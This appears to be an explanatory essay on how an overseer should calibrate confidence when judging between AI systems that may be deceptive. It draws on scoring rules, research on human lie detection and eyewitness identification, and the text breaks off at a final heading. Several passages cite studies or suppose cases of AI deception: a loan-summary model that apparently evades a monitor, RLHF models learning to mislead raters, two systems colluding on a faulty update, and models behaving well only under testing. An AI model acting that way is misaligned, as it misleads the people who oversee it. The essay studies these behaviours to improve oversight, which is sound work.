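# Calibrating an overseer's confidence when judging between possibly deceptive AI systems

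## What calibrated trust means when AI systems disagree

In AI safety, an overseer is a person or an AI model that judges what other AI systems say and reports how far to trust it. Much of this work is adjudication, which means deciding which of two or more conflicting systems to believe. A wrong answer may be an honest mistake or a deceptive statement, which is meant to mislead and which the system usually believes is false. The overseer can seldom be certain, so it should give each verdict a confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that the verdict is right. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the verdicts prove right. This matters in practice because AI developers now let AI models do much of the judging and then train other models on the verdicts, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes.

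Suppose a company asks two AI systems whether a large software update would let an outsider get past the login page. System A answers no and system B answers yes. The engineer in charge has an hour to review 40,000 lines of unfamiliar code. She reads both explanations and says she is 80% confident that A is right.

One outcome cannot show whether 80% was a good number. If B turns out to be right, this may be one of the 20 cases in 100 that the engineer allowed for. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), an early review of the research, gives an extreme example. A judge who assigns a probability of 0.7 to a single proposition that proves false has not necessarily made an error, but if the judge assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 prove true, the assessments are plainly faulty. Measuring calibration therefore requires a series of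 judgments, and someone must eventually learn the right answers.

### Ten judgments, scored by hand

Suppose the engineer makes ten such judgments, and later testing settles every one. The login question is the first row.

| Judgment | Believed | Confidence | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80% | right | 0.04 |
| 2 | B | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | A | 60% | wrong | 0.36 |
| 4 | B | 80% | wrong | 0.64 |
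| 5 | A | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 6 | A | 90% | wrong | 0.81 |
| 7 | B | 80% | right | 0.04 |
| 8 | B | 60% | right | 0.16 |
| 9 | A | 80% | wrong | 0.64 |
| 10 | B | 90% | right | 0.01 |

If an overseer's average confidence is 80% and 60% of her judgments are right, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of judgments that are right, when that difference is positive.

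A calibration curve gives more detail. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe four steps: collect judgments whose correct answers the experimenter knows or will soon know, group them by stated probability, work out the share correct in each group, and plot that share against the group's average stated probability. The engineer was right in one of her two judgments at 60%, two of her four at 80%, and three of her four at 90%. With perfect calibration the points would lie on the diagonal. Hers all lie below it, which is the overconfident side. The curve is also flat between 60% and 80%, and *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) treats flat stretches as a sign of weak discrimination. Discrimination is how well judgments or scores separate true cases from false ones, whatever numbers are attached. Her 80s were no likelier to be right than her 60s. (With two or four judgments behind each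 point, a real curve of this kind would prove very little.)

The Brier score summarizes the table as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where right counts as 1 and wrong as 0. Lower is better. The last column adds up to 2.72, so the engineer's score is 0.272. An overseer who always says 50% scores 0.25. The engineer picked the right system more often than not but still scored worse than that overseer, because three confident misses account for 2.09 of the 2.72.

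Glenn Brier devised the score at the US Weather Bureau for rain forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added the squared differences between forecast and outcome for both "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of today's 0 to 1. Brier also warned forecasters against forecasting only probabilities of 0 and 1 when their skill did not justify it.

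### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

The score mixes two properties. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take them apart, and Lichtenstein and colleagues give the version that suits a judge who first picks an answer and then states a confidence:

Brier score = c(1 − c) + calibration error − resolution

Here c is the overall share of right judgments. Calibration error is the average squared distance between the judge's stated confidence and the share of judgments that proved right in each group. Resolution, a measure of discrimination, is the average squared distance between each group's share and c. For the engineer, the three terms are 0.24, 0.047 and 0.015, and 0.24 + 0.047 − 0.015 = 0.272, as before. If she had made the same choices but stated 50%, 50% and 75% instead of 60%, 80% and 90%, her calibration error would be zero and her score would be 0.225.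 Squaring hides whether the judge was overconfident or underconfident, so overconfidence needs to be reported separately.

An overseer can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. An overseer who chooses between A and B by coin toss and always reports 50% confidence will be right half the time, as reported, but nobody learns anything from the reports. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers that always predict the base rate (the overall share of positive cases), which are well calibrated but don't discriminate between positive and negative cases.

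An overseer that says 99% five times and is right every time, then says 90% five times and is right three times, is overconfident by 14.5 points, but its stated confidence still separates the safe judgments from the shaky ones very well. Its Brier score is 0.165, and relabelling the two groups 100% and 60% would lower that to 0.12. This fault is better than always saying 50%, because someone else can do the relabelling, whereas no adjustment would extract information from a constant 50%. Brier found the same fault in a series of 85 rain forecasts, where it rained about half the time when the forecaster had stated 80% or more, and he advised adjusting the scale.

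Experiments also show that better calibration does not always come with better discrimination. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. They were correct about 70% of the time, but almost half of their answers were near-certain (10% or lower, or 90% or higher). One group then practised alongside an AI that displayed cautious probabilities. Its calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, with no clear gain in discrimination over the other groups. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) similarly found that the best-calibrated ways of estimating an AI model's confidence are not always the best at picking out its correct answers.

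*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that closely resembles the engineer's situation. Two instances of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued opposite sides of factual claims about COVID-19, and people judged which was right. The judges' final answers were correct in 70.1% of 448 sessions. They were right less often than their stated confidence implied, and the gap was largest at confidences over 80%. Their Brier score was 0.231, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always stating 50% confidence. If they had made the same choices but stated 70% confidence every time, they would have scored about 0.21, so the variation in their stated confidence hurt their score more than it helped.

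### Three questions behind one number

An overseer who is 80% confident that A is right has made a judgment about which answer is correct. People easily mistake this for a judgment about whether B is deceiving or how far to trust B next time.

Suppose the engineer thinks that half of the wrong answers she gets from such systems are honest mistakes. Then her 80% implies a probability of about 40% that B is deceiving her, and about 10% that A is. A colleague who agrees with her 80% about the software, but thinks nearly all wrong answers are honest mistakes, would put the probability of deception by B at a few per cent.

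Deception is also much harder to score. Testing the update settles whether the login is safe, but not what B was trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome. They distinguish it from plain error, hallucination (fluent invention) and saying false things without deceptive intent. Labelling a case therefore requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, which they argue researchers often cannot support. One of their examples is a model that learned to summarise loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities and a penalty for mentioning nationality. It began describing the disfavoured applicants more critically. This may be a plan to fool the monitor or a habit learned in training,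 and the summaries alone are not enough to tell which. A model that plays a deceptive character on request is just as hard to label.

Agreement among AI judges does not substitute for knowing which responses are deceptive. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), several AI judges labelled the same 600 responses as deceptive or not, and agreement between the two strongest was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper notes that this does not measure accuracy, because no true labels exist for those responses. An overseer may therefore have no known outcomes against which to check their confidence that a system is lying.

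How far to trust a system's future answers is a policy decision more than a factual finding. In *Trust in automation*, a review of how people rely on machines, Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do; overtrust exceeds the system's capability and distrust falls short of it. They add that trust should be specific to the task and the time. B may be poor at login code and excellent at databases, or reliable until an update changes it. Their bases for trust include performance and purpose, roughly ability and motive, so a mistake and a lie should lower trust differently. A mistake about login code is a reason to discount B's answers about login code, while a lie is a reason to discount B wherever the same motive might apply, even on subjects where its record is spotless.

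The philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that when only specialists can assess a claim today, such as the date of a distant eclipse, anyone may be able to check it when the day arrives. Track records guard well against honest error, but less well against a system that behaves well during testing so that it can act differently once in use, a possibility that Smith and colleagues take seriously.

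### Choosing between two speakers

In most research on lie detection, a judge assesses one speaker at a time. When two systems disagree, the judge's ratings of them must also be consistent with each other. "Yes" and "no" cannot both be true of the login page, so the probabilities the engineer gives A's and B's answers must add up to 100%. A judge who rates each system separately can easily break this rule. People tend to judge statements true more often than false, and a judge with this truth bias might give each system 70% when heard alone. Goldman notes that philosophical principles of default trust, which allow a hearer to believe a speaker unless there is reason not to, don't help the hearer choose between the two, because they favour both speakers equally.

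The conflict proves that one answer is false, but not that anyone lied. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Lying could explain some of that gap, but interests can also bias sincere opinions. A system that tries to mislead but has its facts wrong will also sometimes state the truth by accident.

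Agreement between AI systems does not prove safety. If A and B were both trying to get the faulty update installed, both would deny the fault, and an engineer who investigated only disagreements would miss it. Honest systems can also make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues had three leading models from different companies judge pairs of responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

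### The human evidence and its limits

Research on people is the natural place to start, largely because there is so much of it. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) contrasts the many studies of human lie detection with the few on detection by AI. In the human experiments, the researchers usually know who lied, but this knowledge is missing for AI systems. People in these experiments are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eyewitness identification, unlike lie detection, involves choosing among options and attaching a number, much as the engineer does. A witness might pick a face from a line-up and say "90% sure", and researchers have studied for decades when to believe that number.

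The comparison with a courtroom witness is weak in several places. An AI system that answers in text has no face, voice or posture from which a human judge might draw conclusions. Researchers do have some compensation, as Smith and colleagues point out. They can put a model into closely related situations, changing one detail at a time to see what its behaviour depends on, which a court cannot do with a witness.

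An AI speaker can also exist in many copies. Goldman argues formally that a disciple's agreement with a guru adds no evidence if the disciple is just as likely to repeat the guru's claim when it is false as when it is true. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle does not hold in general, but copies of one model answering the same prompt are about as close to Goldman's slavish followers as real speakers get. Using different models helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they are individually accurate, and when they come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. Hossain and colleagues found leading models from different companies about as correlated as models from one company.

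The most serious difference is training on approval. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects the raters. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with a model arguing for one of them. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but in one version of the experiment, the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Overall, these evaluators chose the wrong answer 58.5% of the time after the training, which is worse than chance. They also accepted wrong answers with more confidence than before, although Wen and colleagues caution that their payment scheme discouraged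 answers of 50%, so the confidence ratings are not true probabilities. Nobody had asked the model to mislead, and the experiment does not show that it meant to. The models were small by current standards, but they had thousands of rounds of practice against the judge's own preferences, which a volunteer who lies in a psychology laboratory has not had.

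## How accurate and how confident people are at judging lies

Most of what psychologists know about human lie detection comes from experiments in which some volunteers make short statements, some true and some false, and others watch, hear or read them and say which are lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pools the results of such experiments in a meta-analysis. It covers 206 documents, dated 1941 to 2005, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 messages from 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 messages, each about 52 seconds long and from a different stranger. The meta-analysis excludes studies that trained the judges, gave them aids such as polygraph records, or had them judge people they already knew.

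The judges were right 54% of the time. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they called about 57% of all messages true.

These rates can also be used to work out how often a single verdict is right. Suppose an average judge hears 100 truths and 100 lies. She accepts 61 of the truths and 53 of the lies, so 61 of her 114 "true" verdicts are right, or 54%. She rejects 47 lies and 39 truths, so 47 of her 86 "lie" verdicts are right, or 55%. Bond and DePaulo calculated the same two figures for 187 groups of judges who heard equal numbers of truths and lies, and the averages were 54.1% and 55.8%. A calibrated judge's confidence should match these figures, so an average person whose confidence averages more than about 56% over a balanced set of such messages is overconfident. The figures would change if the proportion of lies were different.

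Accuracy varies little from study to study. Of 292 groups that gave true-or-false verdicts, fewer than one in seven scored above 60%. The best group scored 73% and the worst 31%, but scores varied widely only among groups with few judgments. Bond and DePaulo therefore attribute the occasional score of 70% to chance. After they removed the variation from sampling different judges, the standard deviation between studies was about 4.5 percentage points.

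Bond and DePaulo also express accuracy as a standardized difference of about 0.40, which is larger than 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. This describes the same performance as the 54% figure. It sounds much better because it divides the judges' edge over chance by the spread between judges, which is small.

### Skill, experience and the medium

If a few people were very good at detecting lies, an organization could find them and make them its overseers. Bond and DePaulo looked for such people in their second meta-analysis, which covered 247 samples and appeared in 2008. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) cites their finding that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect lies. Someone who does very well on one short test has therefore probably been lucky. *The Dark Triad and the PID-5 Maladaptive Personality Traits* (Wissing and Reinhard, 2017)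 notes that people differ more in how readily they believe others.

Professional experience doesn't help people judge lies much better. Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which people from occupations such as policing, psychiatry and auditing judged the same messages as people without such experience. The professionals were no better, and the others scored slightly higher. Across the whole literature, professionals scored 54.5% and others 53.3%, but this gap disappeared after adjustment for differences between the studies. Professionals were more suspicious, calling 52% of messages true, compared with 56% for everyone else.

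The medium matters, and here the findings are mildly encouraging for anyone who judges AI systems from text. Judges did worst with silent video, where they were right 50.5% of the time. They did better with written transcripts, and transcripts, sound recordings and video with sound did not differ significantly. A human judge who never sees the speaker's face seems to lose very little. (A transcript of someone talking is still not the same as an essay that a language model has polished.)

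Familiarity with a speaker improves accuracy slightly. In experiments that directly compared familiar and unfamiliar speakers, judges were 55.9% accurate if they had seen the speaker before and 52.3% accurate if they had not. Judges also tended to believe familiar speakers more. People who talked with the speaker were also more trusting than onlookers, but they were not significantly better at telling lies from truths.

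Only four of the 384 groups in the meta-analysis did a task like adjudication, in which they chose between two statements knowing that one was a lie. Both statements came from the same person, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about how well people choose between two speakers who contradict each other.

### Confidence and accuracy

People's confidence in their judgments of lies is at best weakly related to their accuracy, so it is little help in identifying which judgments are guesses. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 independent samples and found an average correlation of .04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy, which is not significantly different from zero. A 2006 meta-analysis of 108 studies with 16,537 subjects also found no significant relation. Another meta-analysis, covering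 45 experiments in which 7,893 adults judged children's lies, found a small positive correlation.

Correlations like these normally compare judges with one another, using each judge's average confidence and accuracy score, so they show whether confident people are better lie detectors than hesitant people. But an overseer usually needs to know whether her own confident verdicts are right more often than her hesitant ones. *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* makes this criticism of the older research. People also barely differ in skill, which leaves little variation in accuracy for confidence to correlate with.

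The evidence about individual verdicts is mixed. The same article reports that people's judgments that someone was lying were more accurate when made with high confidence than with low confidence. It argues that signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide from noisy impressions, predicts this wherever people can tell lies from truths at all. In *The confidence-accuracy relation*, Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2022) then reanalyzed 12 lie-detection studies with 2,817 participants, using the various measures that earlier researchers had used. None of the 12 studies showed a relation between confidence and accuracy on any measure.

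These results could be reconciled if the relation between confidence and accuracy exists but is tiny. Bond and DePaulo estimate that truths and lies differ in apparent honesty by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. Suppose that impressions of honesty follow two bell curves that far apart, and that a judge with perfect insight into her own impressions reports high confidence only for the most extreme 5%. She would be right about 64% of the time on those messages. But a judge typically sees 16 messages, so on average fewer than one would be that extreme. Real judges presumably also have less insight, so a study could easily miss the effect. By this estimate, even the most confident judgments from brief observation deserve much less than 80% confidence.

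People do seem to be more confident when they believe a message. DePaulo and colleagues found that confidence rose with judges' tendency to see messages as truthful, whether or not the messages were true. Bond and DePaulo's figures don't justify this extra confidence, because when judges saw equal numbers of truths and lies, their "true" verdicts were right slightly less often than their "lie" verdicts.

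In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* (Curci, Lanciano and colleagues, 2019), 50 judges each watched about half of a set of 20 interviews, ten with liars and ten with truth-tellers. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy when the speaker was honest, but with lower accuracy when the speaker was lying. We would expect this if people feel surest when they believe someone, because believing the speaker is correct when the speaker is honest and wrong when the speaker is lying. An overseer can't correct for this because she doesn't know whether the speaker is lying.

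A small piece of evidence suggests that people notice more than their verdicts show. DePaulo and colleagues found that judges were more confident when a message was true than when it was a lie, and Hartwig and Bond add that this held whichever verdict the judges gave. Lies may make people slightly uneasy even when they believe them, but the correlation of .04 suggests that this unease does little to help them judge.

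### Whether people are overconfident

None of these correlations shows that people are overconfident, since judges who always reported 54% confidence would be well calibrated. Finding overconfidence requires comparing confidence and accuracy on the same scale.

Many confidence ratings can't be compared directly with accuracy. Wissing and Reinhard asked 207 people to judge 14 videos of job interviews in which candidates described a job they had held or only claimed to have held. After each video, participants rated their confidence from 0% ("absolutely uncertain") to 100% ("absolutely certain"). Someone who is guessing should answer 0%, despite having a 50% chance of being right. So if participants were right 54% of the time, an average rating of 54% would not show good calibration, and an average of 40% would not show underconfidence.

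Wissing and Reinhard also asked participants how many of the 14 videos they thought they had judged correctly, which can be compared directly with the number they got right. Participants who scored higher on a short psychopathy questionnaire overestimated their accuracy more (a correlation of .20 across participants), although they were about as accurate as everyone else.

Studies can also compare the confidence of groups that use the same scale. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an experiment in which observers watched taped interviews with suspects in mock crimes, who all denied involvement, some truthfully and some not. Observers could not reliably tell which denials were true. Training in the Reid technique, a method of police interviewing, made observers less accurate but more confident. Experienced detectives who later watched the same interviews were no more accurate than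 students, but they were more confident and more likely to accuse truthful suspects.

Two groups with the same accuracy but different confidence cannot both be well calibrated. When accuracy is near chance, the more confident group is almost certainly the worse calibrated. This comparison is better evidence of overconfidence than any of the near-zero correlations, but it comes from one set of interviews and does not show how overconfident the average person is.

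### Why people miss lies

Two common explanations for the 54% accuracy are that people may look for the wrong signs of lying, or that liars may show very few signs. Hartwig and Bond compared these explanations using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for judgments based on uncertain clues. In this model, a judge detects a lie only through cues such as hesitation or missing detail, which act as the lens. The model splits the judge's accuracy into three parts.

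The first part is how well the cues distinguish lies from truths. Researchers measure several cues for each speaker and fit an equation that uses them to predict who is lying. Hartwig and Bond combined 59 such analyses and found that the predictions correlated .36 with actual lying.

The second part is how predictably judges respond to cues, measured by how well the equation predicts whom they will call a liar. Across 30 analyses, its predictions correlated .63 with the judges' verdicts.

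The third part is the match between the two equations. If judges gave each cue the relative weight that it deserves, the equation for lying and the equation for verdicts would pick out the same people, and their predictions would correlate perfectly. Hartwig and Bond estimate the match at .93. Multiplying the three parts gives the judges' accuracy, expressed as the correlation between actual lying and the verdict:

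.36 × .63 × .93 = .21

Judges of lies therefore weigh the available cues about as well as anyone could ask. Hartwig and Bond compare these figures with averages from 249 studies of other human judgments. (The averages come from many studies, so the last column does not multiply out exactly.)

| Part of the model | Judging lies | Other judgments |
|---|---|---|
| How well cues predict the truth | .36 | .80 |
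| How well cues predict the verdict | .63 | .81 |
| Match between the two | .93 | .80 |
| Resulting accuracy | .21 | .56 |

If judges matched the cues perfectly and nothing else changed, their accuracy would rise from .21 to only .23. If the cues to lying were as strong as the cues in other fields, the same judges would reach .47. This is why Hartwig and Bond conclude that weak cues limit accuracy more than wrong beliefs about cues do. The weakness of the cues also explains why teaching people the correct signs of lying has helped so little.

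The .93 is less certain than it looks because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other three numbers instead of measuring it directly. They had to assume that the errors of the two equations were uncorrelated. If those errors are slightly correlated, as they are in research on other judgments, the match falls to between .73 and .86. Even then, .36 is still the smallest of the three. The .36 covers only cues that researchers thought to measure in human speakers, so it doesn't limit how well a method that uses other information could do.

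Detail helps people judge lies, because true statements contain more of it than lies do and judges tend to believe detailed statements. Eye contact has no correlation with lying and only a weak one (−.15) with the verdicts people give, yet in a survey of 58 countries, the most commonly reported belief about liars in 51 of them was that they look away. People evidently misdescribe how they reach their judgments, so an overseer's stated reasons for distrusting a speaker may be weak evidence of what swayed her.

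Verdicts depended most on how competent the speaker seemed. Apparent competence correlated −.59 with being called a liar but only −.02 with lying, although the second figure comes from three studies with 90 speakers. If that figure holds up, it is a problem for people who judge AI systems, which can sound competent about almost anything.

Hartwig and Bond also found that cues were on average almost three times as strongly related to people's verdicts as to actual lying. They think people are usually right about a cue's direction but overestimate its strength. That could contribute to overconfidence, but their analysis did not include confidence ratings. A study published in January 2026 reported that few nonverbal cues were related to lying, and most of those only weakly.

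### Higher stakes, questions and evidence

Critics object that laboratory lies are trivial and that judges have no outside evidence and usually can't question anyone. The first objection is the weakest. Researchers have also studied murderers' lies, lies to romantic partners and lies during criminal interrogations, and Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy stays within a few points of 50% for high-stakes lies too. In 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, motivated speakers' lies were slightly easier to spot. In the literature as a whole, judges were 53.4% accurate with unmotivated speakers and 53.9% accurate with motivated ones.

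Higher stakes also made speakers seem less truthful, whether or not they were lying, especially when judges could see them. Bond and DePaulo argue that people who fear being disbelieved look the way others expect a guilty liar to look.

The objection about evidence is much stronger, and Bond and DePaulo share it. In the experiments, judges must decide immediately, without being able to check the facts or learn about the speaker's motives. People who describe how they discovered a real lie rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They say they found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from other people. The 54% is therefore a good estimate of how accurately people judge a short statement alone, but not of how accurately an investigator can judge with records and time.

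Questioning can help judges detect lies if it makes liars and truth-tellers behave differently. Hartwig and Bond describe a 2005 experiment in which every suspect had touched a briefcase, but only the liars had stolen a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by revealing that the suspect's fingerprints were on the briefcase, both groups gave plausible explanations. They might say they had moved it while looking for something. Judges could not tell the true denials from the false ones.

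In another version, the interviewer kept the fingerprints secret and asked whether the suspect had seen or touched a briefcase. Liars often said that they had not been near it, which contradicted the evidence. The interviewer had created a useful cue, which raises the first of the three numbers in the lens model, but the judges had not become better at spotting lies. A contradiction is still not proof of lying, because an honest person may have forgotten the briefcase.

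Other methods try to make lying take more effort. In a 2008 experiment, liars and truth-tellers differed more when suspects told their stories in reverse order, and judges were more accurate than when they heard the stories in normal order. Another approach uses memory aids from police interviews with witnesses. Truth-tellers can use them to recall more, while liars have to invent more or leave gaps.

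Researchers dispute how much these methods help. A 2017 meta-analysis by Vrij and colleagues supported making lying more mentally demanding, but Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) reanalysed its data and rejected its estimate as inflated. They argue that the meta-analysis mixed different measures of success, relied on unreliable data and found a larger effect because its comparison groups had abnormal results. One successful experiment with stories told in reverse order is therefore not a good reason to expect large gains in practice.

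The two kinds of questioning also differ in how well they should carry over to AI systems. Asking for a story in reverse order works, if it does, because a person has trouble keeping a false story straight while rearranging it. A language model may be able to do that easily. Withholding evidence depends only on the liar not knowing what the evidence shows. An engineer who has server logs could ask a system what it did and only then show it the logs, provided the system cannot read them itself.

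## When eyewitness confidence predicts accuracy

Psychologists long thought that an eyewitness's confidence was about as poor a guide to accuracy as a lie judge's. In a typical experiment, volunteers watch a staged crime and then look at a lineup, which normally places one suspect among five or more fillers, people the police know to be innocent. Each volunteer picks someone or says that the culprit is not there, and then rates how sure they are. In the early studies, the correlation between confidence and accuracy mostly fell between .00 and .20. Researchers have since become much more optimistic because they started to analyse the same kind of data differently, as Wixted and Wells (2017) explain in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*.

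The early studies mixed witnesses who picked someone with witnesses who picked nobody. In 1995 Sporer, Penrod, Read and Cutler looked only at those who had picked someone, and found an average correlation of .41 between confidence and accuracy across 30 experiments. Psychologists usually count this as a medium-to-large effect, but later papers often cited it as evidence that confidence is a poor guide. American courts took the same view. In 2005 the Georgia Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty, and in 2012 New Jersey adopted jury instructions that describe confidence as generally unreliable.

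### How a low correlation can hide good calibration

In 1996 Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed that the correlation between confidence and accuracy can be low even when witnesses are perfectly calibrated. Suppose 100 witnesses each pick someone from a lineup. Fifty say they are 70% sure, and 35 of them are right. The other fifty say they are 90% sure, and 45 of them are right. These witnesses are perfectly calibrated, but the correlation is only .25.

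Now suppose that half the witnesses say 60% and half say 100%, and that each group is again exactly as accurate as it claims. Overall accuracy is still 80% and calibration is still perfect, but the correlation doubles to .50. (For perfectly calibrated witnesses, the correlation equals the standard deviation of their confidence divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes, which is 0.1/0.4 in the first case and 0.2/0.4 in the second.) The correlation therefore depends on how much the witnesses' confidence varies. Showing every witness the same video keeps that variation small. *Accuracy and Confidence in Person Identification* presents evidence of a strong relationship when witnessing conditions vary widely.

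Wixted and Wells make the same point with 30 imaginary witnesses who rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The correlation is .36, but a witness's rating is still very useful to know:

| Confidence | Right, among all picks | Right, among picks of a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 3 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 4 | 5 of 7 (71%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
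| 5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

The last column leaves out witnesses who picked a filler. Police already know those witnesses are wrong, so a court never has to decide whether to believe them. A juror wants to know how often witnesses at a given confidence level are right when they pick the suspect.

Real data show the same pattern. Wixted and Wells obtained the original records of three of the 30 experiments in the 1995 analysis, in which the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged .37. When witnesses picked a suspect, they were right 61% of the time at the lowest confidence and 97% at the highest.

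The near-zero correlations between confidence and accuracy in lie detection probably don't have the same explanation, because the reanalysis mentioned in the previous section found no relation on other measures either.

### Accuracy at each level of confidence

Wixted and Wells then collected 20 later experiments in which adults viewed lineups designed to be fair and rated their confidence within five minutes. Fifteen used a scale from 0 to 100%. Witnesses who picked a suspect with 0–20% confidence were right 63.7% of the time on average, compared with the 50% that guessing would usually give. Those with 90–100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time on average, and between 94.2% and 99.7% of the time in every experiment.

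Fillers account for part of that 97%. In a hypothetical set of eight-person lineups, 80 very confident witnesses correctly pick the culprit, while another 80, equally confident, pick someone from a lineup that does not contain him. Half of these witnesses are wrong, but the 80 wrong picks are spread over eight people, so only about ten land on the innocent suspect. The other 70 or so land on fillers, who are known to be innocent, so those errors are caught before anyone relies on them. Of the roughly 90 suspects picked, 80 are guilty, which is 89%.

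An engineer choosing between two AI systems has no fillers (lineup members known to be innocent) to expose her mistakes, so the share of all picks that are right is the fairer comparison for her. Witnesses' confidence still predicts their accuracy on this measure. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, witnesses were right 27% of the time at 0–20% confidence and 85% of the time at 90–100%, so the most confident were slightly overconfident. Averaged over the 15 experiments, calibration was almost perfect. Confidence was a weaker guide when witnesses said that the culprit was not in the lineup.

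Police records suggest the same, although nobody can be certain who was guilty in real cases, so researchers compare how often witnesses pick suspects and fillers, who are known to be innocent. In Hennepin County, Minnesota, 25 of the 26 witnesses who quickly picked a stranger and said they were absolutely certain had picked the suspect. Guessing would have produced about four. Less certain witnesses picked the suspect about 60% of the time.

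Houston police ran 348 lineups for a study in 2013. Highly confident witnesses picked a suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. Each lineup had five fillers, so 17 filler picks suggest about three picks of innocent suspects. That leaves 69 correct picks out of 72, or 96%. If filler picks also count as errors, these witnesses were right in 69 of 89 cases, or 78%. A statistical model of the same data put the accuracy of low-confidence suspect picks at about 50%.

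These estimates assume that the suspects did not stand out in the lineups. If they did, mistaken witnesses would have picked them more often than fillers, and the method would count many of those mistakes as correct. The Houston researchers tested 30 of the lineups on people who had not seen the crime and had only a description of the suspect. These people picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected from guessing.

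Accuracy also depends on how often the suspect is guilty. The Houston model estimated that only 35% of the lineups contained the culprit. In laboratory data adjusted to that rate, high-confidence picks of a suspect were still about 90% accurate, but the accuracy of low-confidence picks fell to 63%. If fewer than a quarter of lineups contain the culprit, even high-confidence picks become noticeably less reliable. In a national survey, more than a third of American investigators thought they needed no evidence before putting someone in a lineup.

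The proportion of correct identifications can change again between the lineup and the trial. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 high-confidence identifications, of which 98% are correct. All 200 innocent suspects insist on a trial, while 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty, leaving 294. Innocent people then make up 200 of the 494 defendants on trial, or 40%, although the witnesses' accuracy at the lineup has not changed. The true plea rates may be quite different, but a juror should not assume that an accuracy rate measured at lineups also holds at trial.

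### The five "pristine" conditions

Wixted and Wells attach their conclusions to lineups that meet five conditions, which they call pristine:

1. The lineup contains only one suspect. A witness who guesses will then probably pick a filler, and police will know that she is wrong. If everyone in the lineup is a suspect, any guess incriminates someone.

2. The suspect does not stand out. If the witness described a man with a moustache and only the suspect has one, she may pick him whether or not he is guilty. Matching the description is not always enough. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault he did not commit, after police had come to suspect him because he resembled a sketch made with the victim's help. Anyone found in this way will look like the witness's memory of the culprit, so the fillers should resemble the sketch too.

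3. The officer warns the witness that the culprit may be absent. This protects against witnesses who feel obliged to pick someone. According to the National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, a set of slides summarizing the research, the warning reduced mistaken picks from lineups without the culprit from 70% to 43%. Correct picks from lineups that did contain him fell only from 59% to 54%. A remark beforehand that police have caught the man can largely cancel the warning.

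4. The person running the lineup does not know who the suspect is, and so cannot give hints. In a 2001 experiment, Garrioch and Brimacombe led some lineup administrators to believe that the culprit was in a particular position. Witnesses who picked that person were much more confident than witnesses whose administrator had no such belief. The administrators had a script and instructions not to depart from it, and all of them thought they had given no feedback. So did 95% of the witnesses.

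5. The witness states her confidence immediately, before she can learn whether she picked the suspect. This preserves a record of what her memory alone supported.

The evidence that breaking a condition makes confident witnesses less accurate is strongest for the second condition, that the suspect should not stand out. In one experiment, witnesses who picked the suspect and gave the highest confidence rating were right every time with fair lineups, but only 80% of the time when the suspect stood out. In another, the accuracy of highly confident witnesses fell from about 86% to 66%. Wixted and Wells acknowledge that researchers had not studied in detail how breaking the other conditions affects the accuracy of highly confident witnesses.

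### How confidence grows after the lineup

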